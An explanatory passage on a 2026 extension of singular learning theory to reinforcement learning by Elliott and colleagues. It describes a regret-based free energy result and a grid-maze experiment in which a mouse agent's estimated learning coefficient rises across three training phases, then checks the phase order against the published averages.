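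In January 2026, Elliott and colleagues extended the theory to reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards instead of labelled examples. They revised their paper that November. The agent's regret is how far its expected reward falls short of the best possible. They define a posterior that gives more weight to policies with low regret, and prove a free energy formula with regret in place of loss. A policy with lower regret but higher complexity therefore becomes preferable once the amount of data reaches a critical level, just as a feature does in supervised learning. The theorem requires that no possible course of events earns more than the optimal expected reward from the same starting state. This holds, for example, if actions have predictable results and the network can represent an optimal policy.

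They tested the prediction on a mouse that searches for cheese in a grid of 11 × 11 cells. In some episodes the cheese was always in the top-left corner, and in the others it could be anywhere. Training typically passed through three phases:

- The mouse moved up or left at random, wherever the cheese was.
- It took a shortest path to the corner and collected the cheese if it lay on the way.
- It went straight to the cheese.

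The estimated learning coefficient rose at each transition. Over 25 runs with the same settings, it averaged 28, 126 and 329 in the three phases, with standard deviations of 6, 47 and 85. The pattern of loss falling in steps while the estimated learning coefficient rises in steps therefore also appears in a deep convolutional network with a different kind of objective.

Two other observations complicate the comparison. In the last phase, the complexity estimate fell gradually in every run while the policy hardly changed, which Elliott and colleagues attribute to the network finding simpler ways to represent the same behaviour. A feature's measured complexity therefore depends on when in training it is measured. Some runs also skipped the middle phase, especially when delay reduced the reward's value only slightly and the cheese was often away from the corner. Bayesian selection can also skip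 phases if a later solution has a better trade-off between loss and complexity.

The published averages allow a rough test of whether it should have done so here. In the 25 runs, the cheese was placed randomly in 60 percent of episodes, and each step of delay reduced the reward by 2 percent. The definitions of the three policies imply that regret drops by roughly 0.14 in the first transition and 0.37 in the second. Dividing each drop by the corresponding rise in the learning coefficient gives about 0.0014 and 0.0018 per unit. Since the second ratio is higher, the leading terms of the free energy favour a direct move from the first phase to the last, but training usually stopped at the middle phase. The ratios are close, and the estimates vary enough between runs that the true order could be reversed.

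To connect the theory with training, Elliott and colleagues take the sample size to be the number of episodes seen so far, which is the batch size times the number of training steps. This number grows during training, as it would not with repeated passes through a fixed data set. But they describe the precise relationship between their posterior and stochastic gradient descent as an open problem. Their theorem also covers only local minima of the regret, and they do not prove that the first two phases are local minima rather than saddle points.
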